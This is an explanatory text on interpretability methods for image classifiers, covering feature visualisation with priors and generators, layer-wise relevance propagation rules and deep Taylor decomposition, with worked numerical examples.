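The earlier searches correspond to particular choices of p(x). Using no prior treats all images as equally likely, while penalising the squared norm assumes a bell-shaped p(x) centred on the average image. In the two-class example, the search without a prior never stops, because the probability keeps rising with x. With the penalty λx², the search ends at about 2.92 for λ = 0.001, 1.96 for λ = 0.01 and 1.06 for λ = 0.1. With the correct p(x), it ends at 1, the centre of the positive class.

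The formula also shows how easily the prior can dominate. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so raising the network's confidence from 99% to 99.99% adds only 0.01 to the objective, while the difference in log p(x) between static and a photograph is vastly larger. Among images that the network already classifies with near certainty, the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. A search that maximises the class score instead of the log probability avoids this ceiling, because scores can keep rising.

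### Searching through a generator

It is difficult to write down what makes an image look natural. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator instead, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The method works as follows:

1. Take CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and run photographs through it up to its sixth layer. This turns each photograph into a code of 4,096 activations.
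2. Train a generator to turn each code back into the photograph. Its output has to match the photograph's pixels and its features in CaffeNet. It also has to fool a third network, the discriminator, which learns at the same time to tell generated images from real ones.
3. Fix the generator's weights and feed its images into the network under study.
4. Choose a code, generate the image, and compute the activation of the target unit. Backpropagate through both networks to find how the activation would change with each number in the code.
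5. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises the activation, with a small penalty on its norm. Keep each number between zero and an upper limit based on the codes of real photographs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and display the final image.

Two members of the group, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had already trained the generators for an earlier paper, so the group only had to run the search. By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is the input gradient multiplied by the generator's derivatives. Pixel changes that the generator cannot produce therefore don't affect the search, which keeps out most of the static. Each number in the code also affects many pixels, so the search can adjust a whole object at once.

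The images were far more realistic than earlier ones, with natural colours and whole objects. Generators for CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while the generator for the sixth layer, where each unit has access to the whole image, produced the most coherent results. The group compared the images with their closest matches among the training photographs and found no evidence that the generator was just copying. However, they chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it excited its unit.

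### Units of other networks

The same generator, though trained only on ImageNet, could produce good images for an AlexNet trained on photographs of 205 kinds of places. The images were less sharp for a network that classifies human actions in videos, possibly because its architecture and training data both differed more from those used to train the generator. Quality also fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which were trained on ImageNet but have different architectures. A clearer image therefore does not show that one network has learned clearer features than another.

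The group compared the synthetic images for hidden units in the place network with human-labelled regions of real photographs that excited the same units. The synthetic images usually matched the labelled regions. In one case, they also showed that a unit for television screens responded to people on television. The synthetic images of human and animal faces were poor.

The group also applied the method to a network that classifies whole videos. In the videos synthesised for its classes, successive frames did not follow on from each other. When the group shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's classifications hardly changed, so it was not using the frames' order.

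### Does the image show the unit or the generator?

The realism of the images might come from the generator. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. They altered these by cutting them into quarters and rearranging the pieces for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring them for the third. They then used the unchanged generator on all three networks.

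Units trained on ordinary photographs gave ordinary-looking images, while those trained on altered photographs gave cut-up objects, wrong colours or blurred details. The generator was the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that these properties come from the network. It also supports the view that networks learn something about the overall structure of objects.

A second test concerned classes for which the method produced patches of texture or odd views instead of whole objects. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses and 3% of those of tabby cats, for example, showed a standard view. The group moved the standard-view photographs from five such classes into new classes and trained another network. The units for the new classes produced complete buses and standing cats, so the earlier images had reflected the training photographs.

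Both tests used visible, large-scale properties that the generator could produce. Neither shows what happens when a network relies on fine patterns the generator cannot produce, such as those in many fooling images and adversarial examples. The search will leave out these patterns, however strongly they excite the unit.

### Units with several kinds of preferred input

A unit for bell peppers has to respond to red, green and yellow ones, whole or sliced. A single synthetic image may mix these types, and Erhan and colleagues had found that random starting points often lead to the same result. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) therefore chose the starting points deliberately.

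For each class, they took its roughly 1,300 training photographs and recorded the 4,096 activations each one produced in the network's seventh layer. They compressed these to 50 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to two by t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar images close together. A clustering program divided the points into ten groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started activation maximisation from that blurred average. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels in a way that preserved sharp edges.

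The images produced for the "grocery store" unit showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front from the car park. The network gave some of these images a higher probability for another class, such as "custard apple", than for "grocery store". Hidden units showed the same variety only from the third layer upwards. One unit in the sixth layer seemed to combine a turtle with a diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so it may respond to underwater scenes in general.

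The starting image supplies part of the layout and colour, so the result is weaker evidence of what the network has learned. However, the starting image does not fully determine the result. For one hidden unit, averages that looked like a photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. Starting from stuffed peppers produced a whole pepper, possibly because the network gives little weight to the stuffing. The group also had to choose the number of clusters by hand, so ten images do not mean that a unit has ten kinds of preferred input.

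The generator method's images for a class tended to lack variety, sharing one composition and resembling the few photographs that activated the unit most. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* with a three-part update. One part moves the image towards more probable images in general, another raises the log probability of the class, and the third adds random noise so that the search keeps exploring.

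The first part requires the gradient of log p(x), which they estimated with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise. If R(x) is its output for x and the noise has variance σ², then

gradient of log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

Removing noise moves an image towards places where real images are more common. If p(x) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best denoiser for σ = 0.1 changes x = 2 to about 1.98. The formula then gives −1.98, close to the true gradient of −2. The group applied this to the generator's codes instead of to pixels. A first version did little to improve the images, but using the generator as part of the denoiser made them much more varied.

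### The dilemma of the prior

Montavon and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to how closely the prior fits the data. With no prior, or a very coarse one, the search maximises only the class probability and can end far from any real image. In the example with two classes, x grows without limit. A slightly underfitted prior, such as one that only favours natural colours, rules out some unrealistic images, much as the penalty with λ = 0.01 stops the search at 1.96. A well-fitted prior leads to a typical member of the class, which is x = 1 in the example. With an overfitted prior, the result depends mostly on the prior. If the prior is concentrated on a single training example at 0.4, the answer will be close to 0.4 for almost any classifier.

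The best prior depends on the purpose. If researchers want to understand a concept that the network predicts correctly, the main danger is underfitting, because the image may not be representative of the class. Overfitting is the main danger when they are checking the network for faults, because a strong prior can hide them. Montavon and colleagues consider a slightly underfitted prior sufficient for such checks. Even an accurate model of natural images would rule out the fooling images of 2014, which reveal a real weakness but are extremely improbable.

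Researchers cannot tell from the network's response whether a prior is too strong. Montavon and colleagues compared three priors on a small MNIST network: a penalty on the distance from the average digit of the class, a learned density model, and a generator. The network classified all the resulting images with full certainty, but only the density model and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading images, because it may be unclear whether a feature comes from the prior or the network.

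They also describe a case in which a strong prior did not hide a fault. They used the generator to find images that a captioning network would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches without birds. To check this on a real photograph, they edited out a bird sitting on a branch, and the network still mentioned the bird.

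## 2015: dividing a prediction among the pixels

In July 2015, Bach and colleagues published a method for dividing a photograph's score among its pixels, which neither a gradient nor a synthetic image does. Most of the group worked in Berlin, and one member, Klaus-Robert Müller, had helped develop the explanation vectors of 2009.

They assumed a classifier whose output f(x) is above zero if it detects the class in image x and below zero if it does not. An output of zero means that the classifier is completely undecided. They wanted to give each pixel a number, its relevance R, so that

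f(x) ≈ R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

A pixel with positive relevance contributed evidence for the class, and one with negative relevance contributed evidence against it.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example about two investments to show how a decomposition differs from a gradient. Suppose an investor's capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, while a decomposition shows how much of the investor's existing capital came from each investment.

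### Conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output, whose relevance is f(x), and passes relevance backwards one layer at a time. The total must stay the same throughout:

f(x) = total relevance of the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the pixels

Bach and colleagues compared this to a conservation law. They also required each unit to pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives from the layer above.

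Conservation alone does not determine how the score is divided among the pixels. Someone could assign the whole score to the top left pixel of every photograph and zero to the others, and the total would be correct. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, even the condition on single units allows this, because all the units in a layer could pass their relevance to the same unit in the layer below.

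The group gave a less obvious counterexample. Suppose a score of 5 is the sum of two contributions, 8 and −3. If we divide the score in proportion to their absolute values, the features receive about 3.6 and 1.4. These add up to 5, but the second feature appears to support the class even though it lowered the score. The group therefore presented LRP as a set of conditions that many procedures can satisfy, and proposed particular rules.

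### The basic rule

The contribution of unit i to a unit j in the layer above is its activation times the connecting weight, zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and zⱼ is the total of these contributions, including any bias. The basic rule divides the relevance of unit j in proportion to these contributions:

relevance sent from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A unit's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the layer above. The method follows the original computation in reverse, so a unit that supplied most of another unit's input also receives most of that other unit's relevance.

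Consider a network with two inputs and no biases:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

f = h₁ + 2h₂

For the input (1, 2), the activations are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 5. The hidden units contribute 3 and 2 to the output, so these are their relevances. The contributions to h₁ are 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 3 divides into 1 and 2. The contributions to h₂ are 3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, which total 1. Since h₂ has a relevance of 2, x₁ receives 3/1 × 2 = 6 from it and x₂ receives −2/1 × 2 = −4. The relevance of x₁ is therefore 1 + 6 = 7 and that of x₂ is 2 − 4 = −2, which add up to the output of 5.

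### The epsilon rule

In h₂, the positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so a relevance of only 2 produced the much larger amounts 6 and −4. If the total were even closer to zero, these amounts could be enormous compared with the relevance being divided. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

relevance sent from j to i = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ

The rule adds ε when the total zⱼ is positive and subtracts it when zⱼ is negative. The disadvantage is that some relevance is lost. With ε = 1, the inputs in the example receive about 3.1 and −0.4, which add up to only 2.7.

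A larger ε also changes the balance between positive and negative evidence. It reduces the relevance passing through h₂, where the contributions nearly cancel, more than the relevance passing through h₁. If ε is above 3, the relevance of x₂ becomes positive. Bach and colleagues saw a similar effect in photographs: heatmaps with a larger ε had less fine detail and less negative relevance. They suggested that units with small totals produce much of the negative relevance, but they had checked this on only a few images.

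### The alpha-beta rule

The third rule stabilises the division without this loss by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

relevance sent from j to i = (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the total of the positive contributions. zᵢⱼ⁻ and zⱼ⁻ are the equivalents for negative contributions. Because the two kinds are totalled separately, they can no longer cancel in a denominator. The user can also choose how much weight negative evidence gets. The formula in the 2015 paper has a plus sign and a negative β, so its setting α = 2, β = −1 is the same as α = 2, β = 1 in later papers.

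With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. In the example, h₁ still sends 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, but h₂ sends its whole relevance of 2 to x₁. The result is (3, 2), which again adds up to 5. x₂ now counts for the output, whereas under the basic rule it counted against it. The difference arises because x₂ raised h₁ and lowered h₂, and setting β = 0 leaves out the second effect. With α = 2 and β = 1, the result is (5, 0), if units without negative contributions divide their relevance among the positive ones.

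We can compare these answers with the effect of setting each input to zero. Without x₂, the output rises from 5 to 7, so x₂ lowered it by 2, as the basic rule indicates. Without x₁, the output falls from 5 to 2, a difference of 3, which matches the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. No decomposition of this output could match both effects, because 3 and −2 add up to 1 instead of 5. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the scores from several methods, including the epsilon rule, can match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

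Ignoring negative contributions can also give relevance to an input that has no effect, a possibility that Sarpong and Commey note for some LRP rules. Take f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂). For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel brightnesses, f equals x₁, so x₂ has no effect. But at (1, 1), the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives each input a relevance of 0.5. The basic rule gives x₁ a relevance of 1 and x₂ a relevance of 0.

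### Gradient times input

Near the input (1, 2), both hidden units in the worked example are active, so the output is

f = (x₁ + x₂) + 2(3x₁ − x₂) = 7x₁ − x₂

The gradient is (7, −1). Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 7 × 1 = 7 and −1 × 2 = −2, which are the same relevances that the basic rule gives.

This is true of every ReLU network without biases. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that the intermediate activations cancel. Later that year, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, gave a proof that works down the layers one at a time and also covers max-pooling. Suppose each unit j in some layer has relevance aⱼgⱼ, where aⱼ is its activation and gⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This is true at the top, where the derivative is 1. An active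 ReLU's activation equals its total input zⱼ, so the relevance it sends to unit i is

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × aⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

Adding this up over all active units j gives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, that sum is the derivative with respect to aᵢ, so the relevance of unit i is also its activation times the derivative. The same argument applies at each layer down to the pixels. Inactive units can be left out of the sum because they have zero relevance and pass back no derivative.

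The equality still holds in a network with biases if each bias keeps its own share of the relevance, but the pixels' shares then no longer add up to the score. In the network from the first section, the gradient at (2, 1) is (2, 4), so gradient times input is (4, 4), which adds up to 8, while the score is 6. The difference of −2 comes from the bias of −1 in h₁, which the output multiplies by 2.

Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other nonlinear functions. They showed that, when ε is negligible, the epsilon rule multiplies the input by a modified gradient, which replaces each nonlinear function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, both are 1. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so its ratio becomes very large for inputs near zero. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In their experiments, the rule failed to produce meaningful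 heatmaps for networks with sigmoid units, because a few pixels received most of the relevance.

LRP's procedure does not use derivatives and works even with units whose output jumps, as Bach and colleagues had emphasised. But in a ReLU network, the basic rule contains no information about the prediction beyond the gradient and the input, so its heatmaps share the gradient's weaknesses, such as noise in deep networks. The alpha-beta rule does not reduce to the gradient in this way.

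But multiplying by the input gives no relevance to any pixel with a value of zero, however sensitive the score is to it. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on images of digits whose background pixels were all zero. The basic rule gave very crisp heatmaps, partly because the background could receive no relevance. When they added noise to the images, these heatmaps became worse, while the plain gradient maps stayed quite stable. So a sharp outline in such a heatmap may come from the image rather than from what the network learned.

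### Bag-of-words classifiers

Bach and colleagues also applied their approach to bag-of-words models, which were still popular image classifiers. These models describe many small regions of an image by their edges or colours, compare each description with a fixed vocabulary of typical patterns, and list how strongly each pattern occurs. A support vector machine then uses this list to classify the image.

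The group reversed this in three steps. They divided the classifier's output among the entries of the list, then divided each entry's relevance among the regions in proportion to how much each region had added to that entry. Finally, they spread each region's relevance evenly over its pixels. For some classifiers the first division is exact. For others, the group approximated it using derivatives at a root point, an input where the output is zero. This idea later became the basis of a theory for choosing LRP rules.

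They first tested this on artificial images, where they knew which parts should matter. The classifier learned to detect polygons in images 102 pixels square, some of which also contained circles. Each training image had one label, with no information about where the shapes were. In a larger test picture, pixels near polygons received positive relevance, those near circles received weakly negative relevance, and empty areas received almost none. Relevance also spread a little beyond the shapes because the regions were up to 36 pixels wide.

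They then trained classifiers on photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2009 challenge, again with labels for whole images. The heatmaps for "person" marked faces and hands. In a picture of a woman looking away from the camera, her hair received little relevance. For aeroplanes, the tail consistently counted against the class, while blue sky seemed to count in favour. The cat classifier responded to fur, but also to wood and plaster with a similar colour and texture. These observations come from selected examples that the group inspected by eye, so they suggest how the classifiers work but don't measure how often the explanations are right.

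### Digits

The experiments on MNIST digits used the basic rule. For the first one, the group trained a network with two hidden layers, which classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly. They explained its scores for both the correct digit and wrong ones. In an image of a 2, for example, the lower part counted in favour of a 6, but the arc at the top counted more strongly against it, so the score for 6 was negative.

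The group then trained larger networks on digits shifted by up to four pixels, so that the networks could not rely on exact positions. They used both ReLU units and tanh units, which follow an S-shaped curve through zero. The best-trained networks were 99.2% accurate. In images of a 4, the blank gap at the top was strong evidence for a 4 and evidence against a 9, because a 9 would have a stroke there. For a 3, the missing connections on the left counted against an 8. The explanations were similar for both kinds of unit.

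Blank pixels could receive relevance here only because the group had rescaled the pixel values to run from −1 for white to 1 for black. If white had been 0, the gap in the 4 would have received no relevance.

To check the explanations, they changed the sign of pixels in order of relevance, turning black into white and white into black. For roughly a thousand threes and a thousand fours, the average prediction for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and the network's predictions for many threes shifted towards eight. The average prediction for the correct digit also fell quickly when they flipped only blank pixels with high relevance. Flipping the pixels with relevance closest to zero had much less effect. The results were similar when averaged over all ten digits.

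They also explained each digit's score for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted most against that class. At some stages, the network classified the altered threes as eights. Fours were harder to turn into nines, although the prediction for 9 rose somewhat.

This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because it compares the heatmap with the network's behaviour. But relevance equals gradient times input in the ReLU network used in the test, so the early part of the result is unsurprising. Flipping a pixel changes its value by −2 times the original, so the predicted change in the score, based on the gradient, is −2 times the pixel's relevance. The test flips the most relevant pixels first, which are the ones predicted to lower the score most. The later flips are a harder test, because the gradient may change as pixels are flipped.

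Blank pixels outside the digit can matter, so the group did not judge heatmaps by how well they cover the object. The Oxford group had judged saliency maps that way in its localisation test.

### Photographs from 1,000 classes

Finally, Bach and colleagues explained predictions from an existing ImageNet network without retraining it. The heatmap for a photograph of a rooster marked the comb and some feathers. The one for a black widow spider marked the legs, the red spots and also the head, which surprised the group. The one for a tabby cat marked the fur but also the road underneath, which had a similar colour and texture. The method assigned little relevance to the boldly patterned wallpaper in a picture of a table lamp, so it was not simply detecting edges.

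The results were less convincing for two photographs of toilet paper, where the network's score for the correct class was low. The group argued that a classifier that recognises a class poorly also gives less informative heatmaps.

Such a heatmap gives one answer to how much the grass contributed to the score of the lawn mower photograph, but the answer depends on the rule. The group computed each heatmap with ε = 0.01, with ε = 100, and with α = 2 and β = 1. The small ε gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, while the alpha-beta rule gave mostly positive relevance. With these values of α and β, a unit that has positive relevance and receives both positive and negative contributions sends out half as much negative relevance as positive, whatever the sizes of the contributions. The group considered this kind of limit on negative relevance reasonable for ReLUs, since they are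 active only when the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones.

### Choosing a rule

Bach and colleagues left the choice of rule to the user, and later studies disagree about which is best. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) compared five settings on ImageNet and on photographs of places. They replaced the most relevant pixels with random colours and measured how quickly the class score fell. The epsilon rule with ε = 1 did best, and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 did worst.

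A year later, however, Montavon and colleagues recommended α = 1 and β = 0 as the default for hidden layers. They suggested α = 2 and β = 1 for users who need negative relevance or find the heatmaps too diffuse. The default has a stronger theoretical justification and no parameter to adjust, but it can show only evidence for a positive prediction.

Researchers now often use different rules in different layers. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues advise using the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a network. They recommend the epsilon rule for fully connected layers near the output, and suggest either the alpha-beta rule or the newer gamma rule for the convolutional layers below. The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance.

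Increasing γ in the gamma rule moves the result gradually from one answer in the worked example to the other. At γ = 0, the rule is the same as the basic rule and x₂ has a relevance of −2. The relevance is zero at γ = 1/3 and 1 at γ = 1, and it approaches 2 as γ becomes very large. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested values between 0 and 0.25 in the convolutional layers of image classifiers and found that performance depended strongly on the value chosen. *EVO-LRP* (2025) sets the parameters with an evolutionary search instead of the usual rules of thumb.

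The user also decides how to colour the heatmap. Bach and colleagues usually divided all the relevances in an image by the largest absolute value. This makes the strongest pixel equally bright in every heatmap, even if the classifier found almost no evidence for the class. Dividing by the largest value across a set of images avoids this and lets the viewer compare them. Choosing a rule for dividing relevance is harder, because each rule gives a different account of what the pixels contributed. The group left open whether dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions had a mathematical justification.

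## 2015 to 2017: deep Taylor decomposition

In December 2015, Montavon and colleagues, five of the six people behind LRP, published a theory intended to justify its rules, which had so far been chosen mainly heuristically. They wanted to derive the rules from a definition of what a pixel contributes, as backpropagation can be derived from the definition of a gradient. As Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) point out in the journal version, backpropagation passes numbers back through the layers, but its result is the gradient of a function, which has a meaning independent of that procedure.

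### Taylor decomposition at a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function f around a chosen point x̃, using the function's value and gradient there:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + g₁(x₁ − x̃₁) + g₂(x₂ − x̃₂) + …

where g₁, g₂, … are the partial derivatives at x̃. If x̃ is a root point, f(x̃) is zero, and each remaining term belongs to a single pixel. The relevance of pixel i is then

Rᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

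Bach and colleagues had already used this for some of their bag-of-words classifiers. Economists had a related method from 1973 for analysing the wage gap between men and women.

The result depends on the root point x̃. A good root point removes what the classifier detects and changes as little else as possible. Montavon and co-workers give the example of a photograph of a building among trees, for which a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − x̃ then contains only the building, so the surroundings receive no relevance. One way to make this criterion precise is to choose the root point nearest to x.

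The nearest root is hard to find for a whole network. The search has to evaluate the network many times and can get stuck because the problem is not convex. It also closely resembles the search for an adversarial example, so it may bring the network's output to zero through changes that nobody can see, and a heatmap of those changes would be of little use to the user.

Even a correct root may leave part of the score unexplained, because the expansion leaves out the function's curvature. For example, f(x) = x² has its root at 0, where its derivative is also 0. At x = 3 the function equals 9, but the decomposition assigns no relevance.

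### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

To compare methods, Montavon and colleagues defined three properties. They assumed that f is never negative and that zero means the object is absent.

- A heatmap is conservative if the relevances of all pixels add up to f(x), for every input.
- It is positive if no pixel ever has negative relevance.
- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

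A consistent heatmap must be zero everywhere when the classifier detects nothing, because non-negative values can sum to zero only if they are all zero. But consistency is a weak requirement, since spreading the score evenly over all the pixels satisfies it. Requiring positivity also rules out pixels that count against the class, though some did in Bach and colleagues' digit experiments.

Decomposition at the nearest root is positive, at least if a smooth function replaces the ReLU, because the gradient at that root points towards the input. The decomposition is generally not conservative, because the function is curved.

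Sensitivity analysis is also positive but not conservative. Montavon and colleagues scored each pixel by its squared derivative and showed that this is a Taylor decomposition at a point extremely close to the input, in the direction where f falls fastest. In the worked example from the section on LRP, the score was 5 and the gradient was (7, −1). If we step back by 0.001 times the gradient, the two features receive 0.049 and 0.001. The remaining 4.95 is the score at the new point, which the method does not assign to either feature.

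### One small decomposition per unit

Montavon and colleagues avoided searching for a root point of the whole network by decomposing each unit separately. A ReLU unit is linear wherever it is active, so a simple formula gives its roots and a first-order Taylor expansion is exact in that region.

They started with a network that has one hidden layer and adds up its activations:

aⱼ = max(0, x₁w₁ⱼ + x₂w₂ⱼ + … + bⱼ), with bⱼ ≤ 0

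f = a₁ + a₂ + …

The first step divides f among the hidden units. Activations cannot be negative, so the only root of their sum is the point where they are all zero. The derivative of the sum with respect to each activation is 1, so the relevance of unit j is its activation, Rⱼ = aⱼ.

The second step divides the relevance of each active unit among the inputs. Start at the input x and move in some direction v until the unit's activation reaches zero, at x̃ = x − tv. Along the way, the activation falls by t(w₁ⱼv₁ + w₂ⱼv₂ + …). This must equal aⱼ, which determines t. Substituting it into the Taylor formula gives

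relevance sent from j to i = wᵢⱼvᵢ / (w₁ⱼv₁ + w₂ⱼv₂ + …) × Rⱼ

The shares add up to Rⱼ whatever the direction, so the only choice left is v.

### Three directions, three rules

If the inputs can be any real numbers, we can choose the nearest root. The activation falls fastest in the direction opposite to the unit's weights, so we set vᵢ = wᵢⱼ and get the squared-weight rule:

relevance sent from j to i = wᵢⱼ² / (w₁ⱼ² + w₂ⱼ² + …) × Rⱼ

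We can apply this to the earlier worked example by moving the factor of 2 in its output into the weights of the second unit:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 6x₁ − 2x₂)

f = h₁ + h₂

At (1, 2), the activations of h₁ and h₂ are 3 and 2. The squared weights of h₂ are 36 and 4, so it sends 1.8 to x₁ and 0.2 to x₂. The weights of h₁ are equal, so it sends 1.5 to each. The totals are 3.3 for x₁ and 1.7 for x₂.

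However, the nearest root for h₁ is (−0.5, 0.5), and the first value is impossible if the inputs are activations of ReLU units, which cannot be negative. For non-negative inputs, Montavon and colleagues therefore lowered only the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to their size, and left the others unchanged. If these inputs all reached zero, only negative contributions and a bias of at most zero would remain, so the unit must become inactive by then. Searching for the root in this direction gives the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which Bach and colleagues had offered as one setting among many.

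The third rule is for pixels, which have a lowest value l ≤ 0 and a highest value h ≥ 0. It moves pixels with positive weights towards l and pixels with negative weights towards h. Each pixel's share is then proportional to

wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − l) if the weight is positive, and wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − h) if it is negative

Neither expression can be negative. A pixel with a value of zero can now receive relevance, which is impossible under the basic LRP rule. That rule also fits the scheme, with the direction from the origin to the input.

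| Rule | Root point for h₂ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | (0, 0) | 7 and −2 |
| Squared weights | (0.7, 2.1) | 3.3 and 1.7 |
| Non-negative inputs | (0.67, 2) | 3 and 2 |
| Pixels between 0 and 3 | (0.75, 2.25) | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Under the pixel rule, x₂ receives 0.5 from h₂ even though it lowers h₂, because the rule compares x₂'s value of 2 with the maximum of 3, which would have lowered h₂ further.

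The three deep Taylor rules are all consistent for this kind of network, but they give different results. Montavon and colleagues chose between them by the range of possible inputs, which still allows many directions in which to search for a root. For non-negative inputs, for example, they did not use the nearest permitted root because finding it would have required another optimisation.

The rules also handle negative biases. In the network from the first section, gradient times input added up to 8, but the score was 6. The rule for non-negative inputs gives each feature 3, for a total of 6, because the bias helps determine where the root lies.

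### Finding one digit beside another

To test the rules, Montavon and colleagues trained a one-layer network with 400 hidden units on pairs of MNIST digits. Each image was 28 by 56 pixels and could contain a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had to output 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 was present and 0 otherwise, so all positive examples had about the same amount of relevance to divide. The researchers kept every bias at or below zero during training.

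They compared four methods. For the nearest-root method, they accepted the nearest point at which the output had fallen below 10% of its original value. All four put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but the heatmaps differed:

- Sensitivity analysis gave uneven, incomplete heatmaps, with considerable relevance at the edge of the image, where there was no information.
- The nearest-root method was more selective, but its heatmaps were still incomplete, and much of the relevance was lost.
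- The squared-weight rule gave similar but blurred heatmaps that did not quite line up with the digits.
- The pixel rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the digits and lined up well with them.

The formula for the squared-weight rule may explain why its heatmaps were misaligned. Each hidden unit divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image, and only the total changes. The pixel rule also uses the pixel values.

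The group plotted total relevance against the output for many images and confirmed that both deep Taylor rules were conservative. They had already proved this, so the plot was a check on the implementation. The distractor is a better test, because the network had to ignore it and an explanation should therefore assign it no relevance. However, the group judged the distractor results by eye.

### Relevance as activation times a constant

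In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit's relevance equals its activation, which is a known function of the inputs. In a deeper network, its relevance also depends on the layers above it, so we no longer have a simple function to decompose.

Montavon and co-workers proposed two solutions. The first is to train a small extra model that predicts a unit's relevance from the activations below it. The model has the same form as the one-layer network, so the same rules apply. The second needs no training. It assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a positive number that stays roughly constant:

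Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ

If cⱼ is constant, we can multiply the unit's weights and bias by it, and the relevance becomes the output of an ordinary ReLU unit with known roots. The factor then cancels in the propagation rule.

The assumption also has to hold one layer down. Under the rule for non-negative inputs, the relevance of a lower unit i is aᵢcᵢ, where

cᵢ = sum over j of wᵢⱼ⁺Rⱼ / (a₁w₁ⱼ⁺ + a₂w₂ⱼ⁺ + …)

and w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that cᵢ is nearly constant because aᵢ affects it only through two nested sums, in which many other units take part.

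This argument fails when there are few units. In the worked example, x₁ = 1 has a relevance of 3, so its factor is 3. If x₁ rises to 1.1, its relevance rises to 3.7 and its factor to 3.36. A 10% increase in the input therefore changes the factor, which was supposed to be constant, by 12%. Large layers should reduce this effect, but the tutorial gives no bound on the remaining error.

The theory also requires biases of zero or below. A unit with a positive bias can be active even when all its inputs are zero, and then there may be no root in the region the rules search. The tutorial therefore recommends training networks with this restriction. It also recommends using layers that add activations instead of taking their maximum, and using few fully connected layers. This advice is of little help for explaining a network that has already been trained.

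### Two layers, then photographs

The group next added a second hidden layer of 400 units to the digit network. Sensitivity analysis and the nearest-root method produced noisy and incomplete heatmaps for this network. Both versions of deep Taylor decomposition gave complete heatmaps similar to those for the one-layer network. Training the extra model brought no visible benefit, so the group used the version that needed no extra training for larger networks.

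They applied deep Taylor decomposition to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, using the pixel rule in the first layer and the rule for non-negative inputs in all the others. These networks have positive biases, which the theory does not allow, so they treated each positive bias as an additional unit that could absorb relevance. They also skipped the normalisation layers when propagating relevance backwards.

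The heatmaps marked a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and the wheels of a motorcycle, but little of the grass behind it. In pictures with two frogs or two stupas, they marked both. They were less clear for overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and for a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background. Sensitivity analysis highlighted mainly a few pixels in each picture.

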